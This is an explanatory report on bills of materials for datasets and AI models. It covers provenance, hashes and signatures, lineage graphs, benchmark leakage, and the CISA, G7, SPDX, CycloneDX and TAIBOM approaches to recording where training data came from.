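# Bills of materials for datasets and AI models: recording and verifying where data came from

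## What a bill of materials is and why datasets need one

A bill of materials (BoM) is a structured list of a product's components and how they fit together. Manufacturers have kept such lists for about a century, and software developers have had a standard format for them since 2011. A bill of materials for data applies the idea to datasets and the AI models trained on them. A data BoM describes a dataset, while an AIBOM, which some official documents call an "SBOM for AI", describes an AI model or system, including the datasets behind it. This report uses "the record" for either one where the difference does not matter. A computer can read the record, and cryptographic values in it let an outsider check parts of it.

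When a supplier withdraws its articles, a developer has to find every dataset that contains them and every model trained on those datasets. A company buying a model may want to know whether the seller had the right to use the data. Without a record of where the data came from, both have to rely on somebody's memory.

### Parts and lots

According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026), the earliest bills of materials were engineering drawings from the First World War that listed the parts of weapons and their quantities. In the 1960s, IBM designed its Information Management System to track millions of parts for the Apollo spacecraft, and the system turned the paper list into a hierarchy with versions. The hierarchy matters because a part such as an engine is one line in a car's list but has a long list of its own parts.

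A parts list describes a design, so it is little help when one delivery of a part turns out to be bad. For that, a factory needs a bill of lots, which lists the exact batches that went into a particular production run. *Reference-data modelling for tracking and tracing* (Van Dorp, 2004), a doctoral thesis on food supply chains, reprints an example in which a manufacturer makes 100 kg of codeine cough syrup. The syrup has three ingredients, but the bill of lots for this batch has five lines: two lots of codeine (2 kg and 1 kg), two of syrup base (35 kg and 60 kg) and one of cherry flavouring (2 kg, from lot 6542).

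Suppose that lot 6542 is contaminated. The manufacturer searches the same records in the opposite direction and finds that the flavouring went into five product lots: two of the syrup, one of cough drops, one of chewing gum and one of a product called Bubble nummy. These lots used 9 kg, and the store still has 16 kg. Together they account for the 25 kg originally purchased, so the manufacturer knows that no lot is missing from the list.

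*Tracing* means working backwards from a product to its origins, and *tracking* means working forwards from a component to everything that contains it. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) use these terms in *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model* and add that a system may do one well and the other badly. (Van Dorp calls both traceability and uses "tracking" for following goods as they move.) A recall needs both, often in turn, to get from the complaint back to the bad lot and then forward to everything else that contains it. Jansen-Vullers, van Dorp and Beulens (2003), in *Managing traceability information in manufacture*, do both with a multilevel bill of lots, which records which lots went into which at every production step.

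Tracing worked much less well in practice than in theory. Van Dorp cites a study by Rommens and Buijsman, who tried to trace 300 fruit and vegetable products from supermarkets and speciality shops. They traced 30% of the products to the grower and another 18% only as far as a supplier. They could not trace the other 52%.

Mixing is one of the main difficulties, and it applies to data almost unchanged. In *ERP in Semi-Process*, Van Dorp, Beulens and Beers (2001) warn about plants that combine several batches and then attach their measurements only to the merged batch. This loses the detail about each original batch, so the plant can't find out which one caused a problem. Van Dorp's thesis adds that each link in the bill can record how the component went in, for instance whether it was attached or blended. The manufacturer can then tell whether a bad component can be removed without making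 the rest unusable.

### How software took up the idea

Most programs consist largely of components that other people wrote. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists those components. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, took up the subject in 2018. Its notice of the first meeting, *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018), credits academics with seeing the value of a "software bill of materials" as early as 1995. Formats already existed when NTIA began. The first version of SPDX, a format for describing software packages and their licences, dates from August 2011, and that of CycloneDX, which its makers designed with security flaws in mind, from March 2018. NTIA wanted agreement among the companies that write software and those that buy it.

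The agency convened them in Washington on 19 July 2018. In *Progress on Software Component Transparency*, Friedman (2019), then NTIA's director of cybersecurity initiatives, compared an SBOM to the ingredient list on a food packet. The first documents from the process came out in November 2019, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Executive Order 14028, on software security, sped up the work in May 2021 by giving the government 60 days to define an SBOM's minimum contents. The Department of Commerce did so in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which lists seven data fields: the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, which component includes which, who wrote the SBOM, and when.

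SBOMs are mainly used to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects you. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency. An organisation with SBOMs for its programs can search them for the library's name instead of inspecting the programs' components itself or waiting for each vendor to contact it. SBOMs also help producers comply with the licences of the components they reuse, and help buyers judge a product before buying it.

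On 29 July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies, from 14 countries in all, replaced the 2021 list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, ten of them new. The new fields include each component's hash and licence, the SBOM author's digital signature, the tool that generated the SBOM and the stage of development at which it ran. Two changes outside the fields seem at least as important. An SBOM should now cover all components, including components of components, so that recipients can conclude that a flawed library does not affect them if it is not listed. Where information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they do not know it or are withholding it. The 2021 version asked for such "known unknowns" without separating the two cases.

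These rules were written for code. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, which would include most training data, and the hash field is for executable files. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may need more elements, and leave those to a separate document that the G7 countries published in May 2026. A data BoM is supposed to record the data that an SBOM leaves out. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues for using one for personal data in particular, because an SBOM covers the programs in a system but not the data they store and process.

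### Why data are harder

Suppose a developer assembles a dataset of 150,000 records from 100,000 crawled web pages, 40,000 licensed news articles and 10,000 dialogues written by a named AI model. The developer then uses the dataset to fine-tune a model M, which means training an existing model further on a smaller body of data. The dataset's design has three components: a web crawl, a news licence and a set of synthetic dialogues. The bill of lots identifies the date of the crawl, the specific delivery from the news agency and the specific run of the dialogue-writing model. Repeating the crawl next month would change the bill of lots but not the design.

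Web pages lack the packaging of a software library, which normally arrives with a name and a version number and stays in one piece inside the finished program. A typical pipeline strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and pages that a filter scores as poor, and shuffles what is left together with everything else. The result matches no file that any publisher issued. Unless the pipeline attaches an origin to each record before the merge, the developer can't tell where the records came from, much like the cough syrup plant that measured only its final batch.

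Copying makes the source of data even harder to trace. Anyone can paste a news article into a blog, and the pasted text carries no mark of where it came from. One of the 40,000 licensed articles may well appear again among the 100,000 crawled pages, with the blog's address as its apparent source. If the agency later withdraws the article, a search for the agency's name finds only the licensed copy. Weighing the cherry flavouring left in a store can reveal a use that somebody failed to write down, but copying a dataset uses up none of it, so there is no equivalent check.

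The sources also have sources, and the developer may not know what data the dialogue-writing model was trained on. Many datasets are aggregated datasets, assembled from others that were themselves assembled from others, and the record of where data came from can be lost at each level.

CISA suggests that a recipient who is suspicious of an SBOM can use tools that analyse the finished program and detect components missing from the list. But nobody can open the file that holds the model M and read off the list of news articles, because the file consists of numbers that training adjusted a little at a time in response to many records. In van Dorp's terms, the developer has blended the data into the model rather than attaching it as a programmer would attach a library.

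Barclay and colleagues recognized much of this in 2019, before the present wave of AI models. They wanted scientists who combine data from partners, public bodies and commercial suppliers to be able to show that they had the right to use the data and that the data were what the supplier claimed. They built a pilot system, dataBoM, to record both the parts list and the lots.

### Provenance, and the documents that came before

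*Provenance* is where data came from and what people or programs have done to them since. It is one kind of metadata, or data about data. Other kinds, such as the number of records, their language, their file format and the share that contain errors, describe the dataset as it is now, and anyone who has the dataset can measure them again. Provenance is about the past, so if nobody wrote down at the time that a record came from a certain page on a certain day, inspecting the record will usually not reveal this. *Lineage* is the part of provenance that covers the chain of earlier datasets or models from which a dataset or model derives.

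Much work on provenance came before the idea of a BoM for data. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) refers to W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing how data came about, and to a proposal for a "fair trade certificate" for data. The boundary between provenance and other metadata is less clear in practice than in the definition. The data BoM in the IAPP article covers how an organisation collected personal data, which is provenance, but also who has access to the data and what protects them, which is administration. A licence involves both provenance and other metadata, because its terms are a plain description, but whether they apply to a given text depends on who wrote the text and how the developer got it.

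Researchers had also begun to write documents to go with datasets and models. Zhang and colleagues' chronology dates both *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* to 2018. A datasheet describes a dataset much as a specification sheet describes an electronic part, and a model card explains what a model is for and how well it performs. Both are mainly prose for people to read, which suits information that does not fit in a field, such as why the developer chose these web pages and whom they underrepresent. But a computer cannot do much with a sentence like "we also used licensed news articles", which does not identify the delivery, and a company with 300 models cannot reliably search 300 such paragraphs. Prose documentation and bills of materials have since begun to merge. CycloneDX added fields for model cards and for data in June 2023.

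### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common algorithm, turns any input, from a single dialogue to the whole 150,000-record file, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same value, but changing one comma in one news article gives a completely different one. With a sound algorithm, nobody has a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so if the developer's hash matches the customer's, they almost certainly hold the same bytes. A mismatch is less informative because it could result from either a stray space at the end of a file or a substituted source. The developer has to give the algorithm's name along with the value so that the recipient can repeat the calculation. A developer can also combine hashes into a tree, called a Merkle tree,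 to let someone check one record without handing over the rest.

A *digital signature* ties a document to a pair of matching keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Software uses the private key to compute the signature from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. Browsers use signatures to check that a website is authentic. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact document and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the holder is who they claim to be, and it is reliable only if the mathematics behind it is secure. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use.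 On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected, and both companies are moving their own systems to them. A record that someone may want to check in ten years should probably carry a signature that follows those standards.

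An *attestation* is a signed statement about an item or a step, such as "this job read these files and produced this model". A developer who signs an AIBOM vouches for the whole list, possibly weeks after the work was done. An attestation can cover just one item or step, and the system that did the work can issue it immediately. Software has a framework for this called SLSA, which Google introduced in 2021. Zhang and colleagues describe its core as build provenance, which is verifiable information on how a piece of software was built, by whom and from what inputs. SLSA's levels range from no provenance to build systems that resist tampering. Tamper resistance matters because whoever controls the machine that issues the statements can make it sign a false one.

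### Five questions

Suppose the developer now gives a customer the model M and a signed AIBOM, and everything in it checks out. Calling the data "verified" at this point, as people tend to do, treats five separate questions as one, and answering one does not answer the others.

- Are these the same bytes? The customer can compute the hash of the dataset and compare. This is the easiest of the five, provided that the customer is allowed to have the data.
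- Who says so? The signature leads to a key. Something else has to connect the key to the developer, and the developer may only be passing on what the news agency said about its own articles.
- Is the list complete? If the developer also trained M on a folder of forum posts and left it out, all the hashes still match and the signature is still valid. CISA and its partners are explicit that a signature does not settle the accuracy or completeness of an SBOM.
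- Did these data make this model? The dataset may be genuine and its list of sources complete, while the file that the customer received came out of some other training run.
- Are the data true and fit for use? The news agency may have got a story wrong, the dialogues may contain facts that the AI model made up, and a stranger may have edited one of the web pages the day before the crawl. An accurate record will faithfully list all three sources, and M will have learned from them anyway.

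## How the record represents data made from other data

A dataset's sources often have sources of their own, so the record has to be a directed graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node stands for a dataset, a model or some other item, and each arrow runs from an item to something made from it.

The ancestry of a dataset resembles a family tree, except that the same ancestor often appears on several branches. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the graph behind 83 popular datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The graph contains 430 datasets joined by 971 arrows, with chains up to nine levels deep. One of the 83, open-instruct-v1, includes a dataset called self_instruct both directly and through a third dataset, alpaca. By exact matching of records, 46.48% of open-instruct-v1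 was redundant. Its makers could have listed both sources correctly and still missed the overlap, because finding it requires tracing alpaca's own sources.

Li and colleagues had to do this with AI agents that read papers, web pages and README files, because few of the datasets came with anything like a bill of materials. Their graph therefore omits any source that a dataset's makers didn't mention.

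### Assemblies and runs

The dataBoM pilot by Barclay and colleagues is a web service, called a gateway, where researchers record such a graph as they work. Its basic unit is the *assembly*, one processing step with its inputs and output. The inputs are data sources and *artifacts*, a loose category for anything else that someone might later ask about, such as a licence, a program, a policy document or a list of staff. The output is new data or a new artifact.

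The paper's example has two assemblies. In the first, staff label raw data, and the artifact is the list of who labelled it. The output is a labelled dataset, which becomes the input of the second assembly. That assembly adds the training parameters and produces a trained model. Assemblies can also be chained across projects, because another team can name the labelled dataset as an input in its own bill.

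All of this describes the design. Each time the process runs, the researcher's program requests a new bill of lots from the gateway, which creates a "shadow" item in it for every data source and artifact. The program then uses the BoM to locate the data, fetches them, and writes what it received to the corresponding shadow item.

The worked example is a program that scores the traffic at Hyde Park Corner in London. It has a single assembly, with a camera photo as the input, a trained model as the artifact and a congestion score as the output. The BoM contains the live camera's web address, which stays the same even though the photo there changes. On each run the program fetches the current photo, saves a copy if the researcher wants one, and writes the score and the copy's location to the bill of lots. If a copy was saved, anyone who later doubts the score can look at the photo it was based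 on.

The Hyde Park Corner example was an illustration, and Barclay and colleagues reported no measurements from the pilot. It is hard to tell from one assembly how the design would work with thousands of datasets. The gateway also holds only what the researcher's program writes to it, so one forgotten line of code leaves a gap in the record.

### Links made of hashes

DataBoM joins its items by identifiers that the gateway issues and keeps in an ordinary database, so whoever runs the database could alter an entry. Barclay and colleagues planned to fix this by moving the archive to decentralised storage, with an index on a blockchain. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, protect the links themselves. TAIBOM, short for Trusted AI Bill of Materials, sorts everything into classes, of which these matter most here:

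| Class | What it describes | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any dataset, with its name, location, hashes and time of last access | Parent class of the next entry and of Weights |
| TrainingData | A dataset used for training | The web pages, the news articles, the dialogues |
| DataPack | A collection of TrainingData items | The 150,000 records |
| TrainedSystem | A DataPack and training code, which together produce Weights | The fine-tuning of M |
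| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The file that holds M |
| Config | The system's settings, including which training data belong to it | M's settings |
| InferenceSystem | A Config together with the code that runs the model | The product that a customer uses |

Each object carries a signed hash and a link to the objects it came from. A customer can start at the InferenceSystem and work back through the Config, the Weights and the DataPack to the news articles, checking a hash at each step. If somebody has altered an article since the signing, the hash of that TrainingData item no longer matches. To hide the change, they would need to replace the signed entry and everything that depends on it, which requires the right private keys.

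An arrow can also be a separate signed statement. TechWorks' *What's in the box?* (2024), an earlier description of the project, includes sample claims that a specific dataset is composed of others and that a specific set of weights came from certain code, settings and data. Because each claim is its own document, an outside laboratory could add one, such as a claim that a dataset is poisoned, without the developer having to reissue anything.

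TAIBOM handles data preparation less well. Its classes cover training a model and running it, but none covers a step that turns one dataset into another, such as removing duplicates. In dataBoM, such a step is another assembly.

CycloneDX, the older software format, can express relationships between datasets, though a record can omit them. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends declaring each dataset as a component with its own pedigree, meaning its ancestors and descendants. Components can also contain other components. Safronov and colleagues argue that CycloneDX is too flat to express these relationships, but that seems too harsh, at least for the current format.

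### The running example as a graph

Suppose that the developer of M crawled more pages than the dataset finally contains. The steps, written as assemblies, might look like this:

| Step | Data in | Artifacts | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | List of web addresses | Crawling program | 130,000 pages |
| Filter | 130,000 pages | Quality filter and its threshold | 105,000 pages |
| Deduplicate | 105,000 pages; 40,000 news articles | Matching program | 100,000 pages |
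| Generate | Prompts | Dialogue-writing model and its terms of use | 10,000 dialogues |
| Merge | 100,000 pages; 40,000 news articles; 10,000 dialogues | News licence; shuffling program | Dataset of 150,000 records |
| Fine-tune | Dataset of 150,000 records | Existing model; training settings | Model M |

The bill of lots has the same structure but lists the 3 March crawl, the agency's delivery number 118 and the 9 March dialogue run.

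The news articles go into two steps. One is deduplication, which compares the pages with each other and with the articles and removes exact copies. In this step, the articles affect which pages are kept but don't contribute any text. An arrow into a step means only that the step read the data.

### One query backwards and one forwards

A customer wants to know whose terms M depends on. The search starts at M and follows every arrow backwards, from fine-tuning to the dataset, then to the merge, and so on until there are no more arrows. It returns one news licence, the dialogue-writing model's terms of use, and the terms of 100,000 web pages, which probably nobody has read. It also stops early at the existing model and the dialogue-writing model, because their makers have not disclosed what they trained them on. A careful record marks both gaps as known unknowns.

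Suppose the agency withdraws delivery 118. The search starts at that delivery and follows the arrows forwards. One arrow leads through the merge to the dataset and then to M. Another leads through deduplication to the 100,000 pages and then to the merge, where the search stops because it has already followed that path. The search flags the dataset, M and the deduplicated pages as affected. The pages may be flagged wrongly, since deduplication used the articles only for comparison.

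The forward query is harder to support. A hash link can only point backwards, because M's hash did not exist when the agency sent its delivery. To answer a forward query, somebody has to collect the later records and index them by their sources. The developer can do this for its own models. But if a customer fine-tunes M into its own model, the customer holds the record of that step, and the agency's search will not find it. OWASP CycloneDX lets an author list a model's descendants, but only those the author knows of when writing the record.

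### Sources, files or records

The developer has a choice of how much one node stands for. Safronov and colleagues leave the right level open.

Listed by source, the dataset has three components, and a person can read the list in a minute. But if the owner of one website asks whether M learned from a certain page, the only possible answer is that it may have. Similarly, if the agency withdraws one article, a search can identify the delivery but not the record.

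Files are a natural unit because they already have names and each can have its own hash. But they work well only until the merge. If the developer shuffles the 150,000 records into 15 files of 10,000, each file will contain roughly 2,700 news articles, so withdrawing the delivery will affect all 15.

An entry for every record is enough to answer both the website owner and the agency. At 200 bytes per entry, the list takes only 30 MB for this dataset, but 2 TB for a crawl of ten billion pages. Deduplication also needs more care. When three sites carry the same page and the program keeps one copy, that copy has three origins. If the program records only the site whose copy it kept, the other two origins are lost.

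For most developers, the best compromise is probably to keep the graph at the level of sources and store an origin label next to each record in the dataset. Only people with access to the dataset can then look up the origin of a single record, which may be a drawback or may be intended. Whichever level of detail the developer chooses, the bill refers to the data instead of containing them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) notes that putting the raw data into the bill would be impractical and unwise in many regulated and sensitive settings.

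Li and colleagues make a good case for coarse graphs. Comparing the ancestors of two datasets takes much less computation than comparing millions of records, and it still works after somebody has rewritten the text, when matching by content fails. But a coarse graph cannot measure how much two datasets overlap. Caco-1.3M, a dataset for training models in mathematics, contains 37.95% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. The makers of Caco-1.3M never added the test, but its questions came in through two other datasets. Li and colleagues used the graph to trace this path, but they had to match individual questions to get the percentage.

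### Including somebody else's record

The company that developed the dialogue-writing model may have published an AIBOM with hundreds of entries. The developer of M can copy those entries into its own record or link to the company's document. CISA accepts either method for software bills of materials.

If a developer copies an upstream company's record into its own, customers can search a single document without asking anyone for access. But the copy goes out of date as soon as the company corrects its version, and the developer's signature covers hundreds of statements that the developer cannot check. Upstream sources also differ in how far anyone can vouch for them, and readers of a merged list can't see those differences unless each entry names its original author.

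A link leaves the company responsible for its own statements and keeps the developer's record short. But the record then depends on a document that the company may move, delete or put behind a login. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, a vendor's summary of the new rules, notes that linking is allowed only if the recipient can open all the linked documents.

The link also has to identify a version, which is easy to get wrong. In one of OWASP CycloneDX's own examples, a fine-tuned variant of Meta's Llama 3.2 has a version number, but its ancestor, Meta's original model, has none. The reader can tell which model was fine-tuned but not which version of it. Adding a hash of the linked record would fix this, as long as somebody keeps the old version available after the company replaces it.

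Both methods depend on consistent names. If two suppliers call the same dataset by different names, the combined graph has two nodes for it, and a forward search from either one misses the results linked to the other. Li and colleagues needed a separate agent to match informal names to the identifiers on Hugging Face, the site where developers share most such datasets. Using hashes as identifiers makes the matching automatic, but only for copies that are byte-for-byte identical.

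### Partly derived data

In its document on AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) provides two relationships between components. One component can include another or be "largely derived from" it. The phrase "largely derived from" comes from software, where programmers often take a whole program and develop it in a new direction. The document gives no threshold for "largely", and even a small share of data taken from another dataset can matter a great deal.

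A share is also unclear unless the record gives its denominator. The developer of M used 100,000 of the 130,000 crawled pages. That is 77% of the crawl, which matters to a website owner, and the pages make up 67% of the dataset, which matters to a customer. In Caco-1.3M, the 1,672 leaked questions are more than a third of the Omni-MATH test but only about 0.1% of the dataset's roughly 1.3 million records. Caco is therefore not largely derived from Omni-MATH, but training on it exposes a model to enough of the test to make the model's score meaningless. Recording both shares is easy if the pipeline counts records as it runs, but they are difficult to recover afterwards.

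The arrow can also carry a label for how the new data came about. Li and colleagues use five:

- direct inclusion of the data or a subset of them
- rewriting the questions
- keeping the questions while a stronger model writes long worked answers
- using the old data as seeds from which a model generates new questions and answers
- combining material from several sources

Direct inclusion carries over the original text and any licence attached to it, while generation from seeds may keep none of the original sentences intact. None of the five labels fits the news articles in the deduplication step, so the developer of M would need a sixth, perhaps "compared with", to avoid the false alarm in the forward search.

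Choosing among more labels takes more judgement and leads to more mistakes. When a dataset's documentation said only that it was "based on" another, the agents guessed from context or defaulted to "direct inclusion", so some of the arrows with that label represent unknown relationships. Li and colleagues also store a confidence level and the supporting evidence with each arrow. Developers who write their own records would benefit from doing the same, at least for sources they know only from someone else's description.

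### Data that change daily

Suppose the news agency corrects its articles every day and the developer retrains M every week. The agency's address and the licence don't change, so neither does the BoM, but after a year there are 52 bills of lots. Safronov and colleagues want records to stay current as systems change without being regenerated often, and dataBoM partly achieves this by separating fixed parts from changing ones. The developer still has to decide how much of each week's data to keep.

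Keeping a full copy every week lets the developer reconstruct exactly what M learned from, but it means storing mostly the same 40,000 articles 52 times. If the agency withdraws an article, the developer must also remove it from every copy. Storing only the changes saves most of the space, but one damaged file in the sequence can corrupt the versions for all later weeks. Storing only a hash and a date takes the least space. The developer can then check a copy that somebody else has kept, but can't recover the data if nobody has kept one.

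If the data are in a repository that keeps its own history, the developer can record the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files, instead of storing a separate copy. OWASP CycloneDX does this for datasets on Hugging Face. This works as long as the owner leaves the repository and its history in place.

Leaving out the version can make an entry useless. LiveCodeBench, a programming test for AI models, adds new questions over time, so a training set with no questions from one version may contain many from the next. Li and colleagues found 89 of 101 LiveCodeBench questions in a training set called DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset and traced the leak to version 5 of the test. An entry that read only "checked against LiveCodeBench" would not have helped find the leak.

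## What each entry says: fields and file formats

An entry for a dataset consists of fields such as name, licence and hash. Government agencies and other bodies publish lists of the information that an entry should contain. The makers of file formats decide how to write that information down, so that one company's software can read another's records. An agency can ask for "provenance" without giving further detail, so the makers of a format have to decide whether it is one field or several, whether it takes free text or a value from a fixed list, and whether a record without it is still valid.

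### The G7's ten elements for datasets

The nearest thing to an official list for AI comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, which worked on it from August 2025 to February 2026 and published it on 12 May. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group divides its elements into seven clusters. The cluster for datasets covers data from a model's whole life cycle, so test data belong in it as well as training data. It has ten elements:

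| Element | What it can hold | For the 40,000 news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name that the dataset's creator gave it | Licensed news articles |
| Description | Its use in training or testing; whether it is private or public | Fine-tuning; private |
| Content | Subject matter, file structure, and medium, such as text or images | News; JSON files; text |
| Identifier | Anything that singles out this dataset, such as a web address | Delivery 118 |
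| Hash | The hash of the dataset file | A SHA-256 value |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection method, processing and labelling steps; for synthetic data, how somebody made them | Written by the agency's staff; supplied under a contract |
| Statistical properties | Figures such as mean, variance and range, where relevant | Article length, perhaps |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data are personal, copyrighted, financial, medical or related to national security | Copyrighted; names living people |
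| Dependency relationship | Software for making and maintaining the dataset; any dataset from which it is largely derived | The agency's export program |
| Licence | The type of licence or a link to its text | The news contract |

For the full dataset of 150,000 records, the provenance element would have to cover most of what took six steps to show as a graph. The working group doesn't specify how to divide this information, so one author may write a sentence and another a page. The dependency element combines tools, such as labelling software, with parent datasets. The working group's examples are all tools, so an author in a hurry could easily leave out the parent datasets, which matter far more in a recall.

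Models have 13 elements and datasets have ten. The model elements include the version, the timestamp and the hash algorithm, which datasets also need but lack. Without a version, an entry for LiveCodeBench could fill all ten elements and still not show which questions the benchmark contained. Without a timestamp, an entry for a crawl on 3 March looks the same as one for a crawl a month later. A customer who receives a 64-character hash will probably guess that it is SHA-256, but other algorithms produce hashes of the same length. An author can put all three in the description, where a person might find them but a program would not look for them.

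The working group gives no reason for the difference. Its wording for models closely follows the wording for software (the model hash is that of an "executable component artifact"), so the three elements may simply have been copied from the software text.

### A minimum that is not mandatory

The working group describes its minimum elements as "not mandatory". In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that such a list can hardly serve as a baseline. They treat the 2021 list for software as the model; Friedman was at NTIA when it ran the process that produced that list. The 2021 list contained what its drafters considered necessary for an SBOM to do its job, so a buyer could call a document without those fields inadequate. Because the G7's elements are optional, a buyer can't say the same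 of a record that omits half of them.

Friedman and Leiserson also find some elements too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties". They complain that the G7 agencies did not build on input from the wider community, as NTIA did. If companies can't tell what a record must contain, some will do too little and others will spend money collecting data that hardly help anyone manage risk.

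The G7 agencies were cautious because they wanted a text that experts from all the member countries could agree on, and some of those countries already have, or expect to have, laws or standards on the same subject. They also wanted to be able to revise the list as the technology changes. They considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently. They call the result a first step. ANSSI, the French agency that helped write it, made its status slightly less clear by announcing the document as "the minimum requirements for an AI SBOM" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

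Part of this dispute is about the word "mandatory". The cybersecurity agencies reasonably point out that publishing a paper can't create a legal duty. They could still have separated the elements a document needs to count as an SBOM for AI from those that are merely useful, without obliging anyone to produce one, but they did not. The seven clusters contain 50 elements (Friedman and Leiserson count 48), and apart from the ten about the record itself, the working group calls all the clusters equally important. It therefore treats a dataset's hash as no more important than the system's uptime. Friedman and Leiserson seem to be right on this point.

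Their own proposal for datasets has nine fields that they consider achievable now:

- name
- version or date
- location, or a note that the source is private
- a hash or a similar means of checking integrity
- sensitivity
- licence
- supplier, meaning whoever handed over the data
- creator, if there is a single one
- links to supporting documents

They list four more fields as important but hard to standardise. The *origin* of the data, meaning its underlying sources, may be unavailable to later users and difficult to verify. *Lineage* involves the problems of naming and versioning at every level. *Country of origin* is often unclear because many datasets combine material from several countries. *Processing history* has no settled vocabulary, and a company may not know what happened to the data before receiving them.

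These four fields hold most of what this report means by provenance, but what a developer has to put in them depends on how it divides its data into entries. If the developer of M lists the web pages, news articles and dialogues as three datasets, the news agency's name goes in the supplier field for the news articles. It could instead list only the merged dataset, fill in all nine fields truthfully and never mention the agency.

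Friedman and Leiserson count lineage as achievable for models but not for datasets. The distinction is defensible because a model often has one or two parents with well-known names, whereas a dataset may have dozens. They admit that model lineage also becomes hard to document once somebody merges models or retrains one extensively.

### Datasets in SPDX

The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for datasets. A volunteer working group designed the SPDX fields. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026), written by participants, reports that the group met online for an hour a week from 2021 and let anyone join. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, though only 20 came more than six times. The members included lawyers, researchers, product managers and programmers.

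The group collected 103 candidate fields, partly from model cards and datasheets. It kept a field only if it was relevant and could be represented, and if the members agreed it was needed. Practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to capture every detail, pointing out that most organisations don't keep such information. Studies cited by Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the card is missing or incomplete for more than six in ten models and seven in ten datasets on Hugging Face. The group therefore put adoption before completeness. It published its first draft for comment in May 2023 and accepted 16 of the 20 changes that outsiders proposed. The fields came out as part of SPDX 3.0 on 16 April 2024.

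SPDX groups its fields into profiles, which are optional modules for particular subjects. Rajbahadur and colleagues count 36 new fields in the AI and Dataset profiles, although their separate figures of 20 for AI and 18 for datasets add up to 38. The 18 dataset fields are not all new, because version 3.0.1 of the specification (SPDX, 2024) defines 13 properties specific to datasets and makes five existing software package properties compulsory for them.

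SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires each entry to give the dataset's name, type of data, originator, build and release dates, download location and primary purpose. The entry must also state the declared licence, which came with the data, and the concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. The version and hash are optional, so a record can meet the standard without giving the recipient any way to check that they have the right data.

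Four of the 13 dataset properties offer a menu:

- The type of data has 14 values, including text, image, video, "other" and "noAssertion".
- Confidentiality uses the four colours of the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme from the security industry. Red means that only named recipients may see the data, and clear means that anyone may.
- Availability distinguishes a direct download from, for example, a registration form or a script that collects the data again.
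- Sensitive personal information can be present, absent or not stated.

Another property gives the size in bytes, and one records the sensors that collected the data. The remaining seven are free text. They describe how the data was collected, preprocessed and anonymised, how it is updated, its intended use, its noise and its known biases.

With these fields, a customer's program can find every dataset that its maker has marked as containing personal information, but it can't reliably find every dataset that came from a web crawl, because the collection process is described in free text. One developer will write "crawled", another "scraped" and a third "collected from public sources". Part of the lineage is in free text too. At a conference in Japan in 2022, the working group learned that tracking the lineage of models and of data separately would make adoption harder, so it merged them into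 the field for the collection process. A careful author can still record lineage with SPDX's relationships, which are labelled arrows between entries.

In SPDX 3.0, a dataset is a separate class with its own properties. But the class is a subtype of the software package, and two of its fields suit software better than data. The download location is compulsory, even for a dataset that nobody outside the company may download. The size is in bytes, so there is no dedicated field for recording that 40,000 of the 150,000 records are news articles. The 2021 edition of SPDX, which is still the current ISO standard, has no dataset profile. Safronov and colleagues, who designed TAIBOM, argue that existing formats treat datasets as plain files, which is true of the 2021 edition but not of SPDX 3.0. ISO has a draft of a new edition that includes both the Dataset and AI profiles.

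### How well the SPDX fields were tested

To test the fields, Rajbahadur and colleagues compared them with laws and ethical standards. They found, for instance, that the fields could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information needed to register a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. They also took 46 requirements from eight studies of practical uses and found that the fields covered all of them. Finally, they interviewed ten practitioners without showing them the fields. The fields covered everything the practitioners wanted except configuration and deployment details, which the group had left for a later version.

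The fourth test ran at a large multinational software company from June to September 2024. The fields covered everything on the company's ethics and legal checklists and could supply 60% of the fields in its model cards. For models from other companies, a program that searched websites and databases could fill in 40% of the fields.

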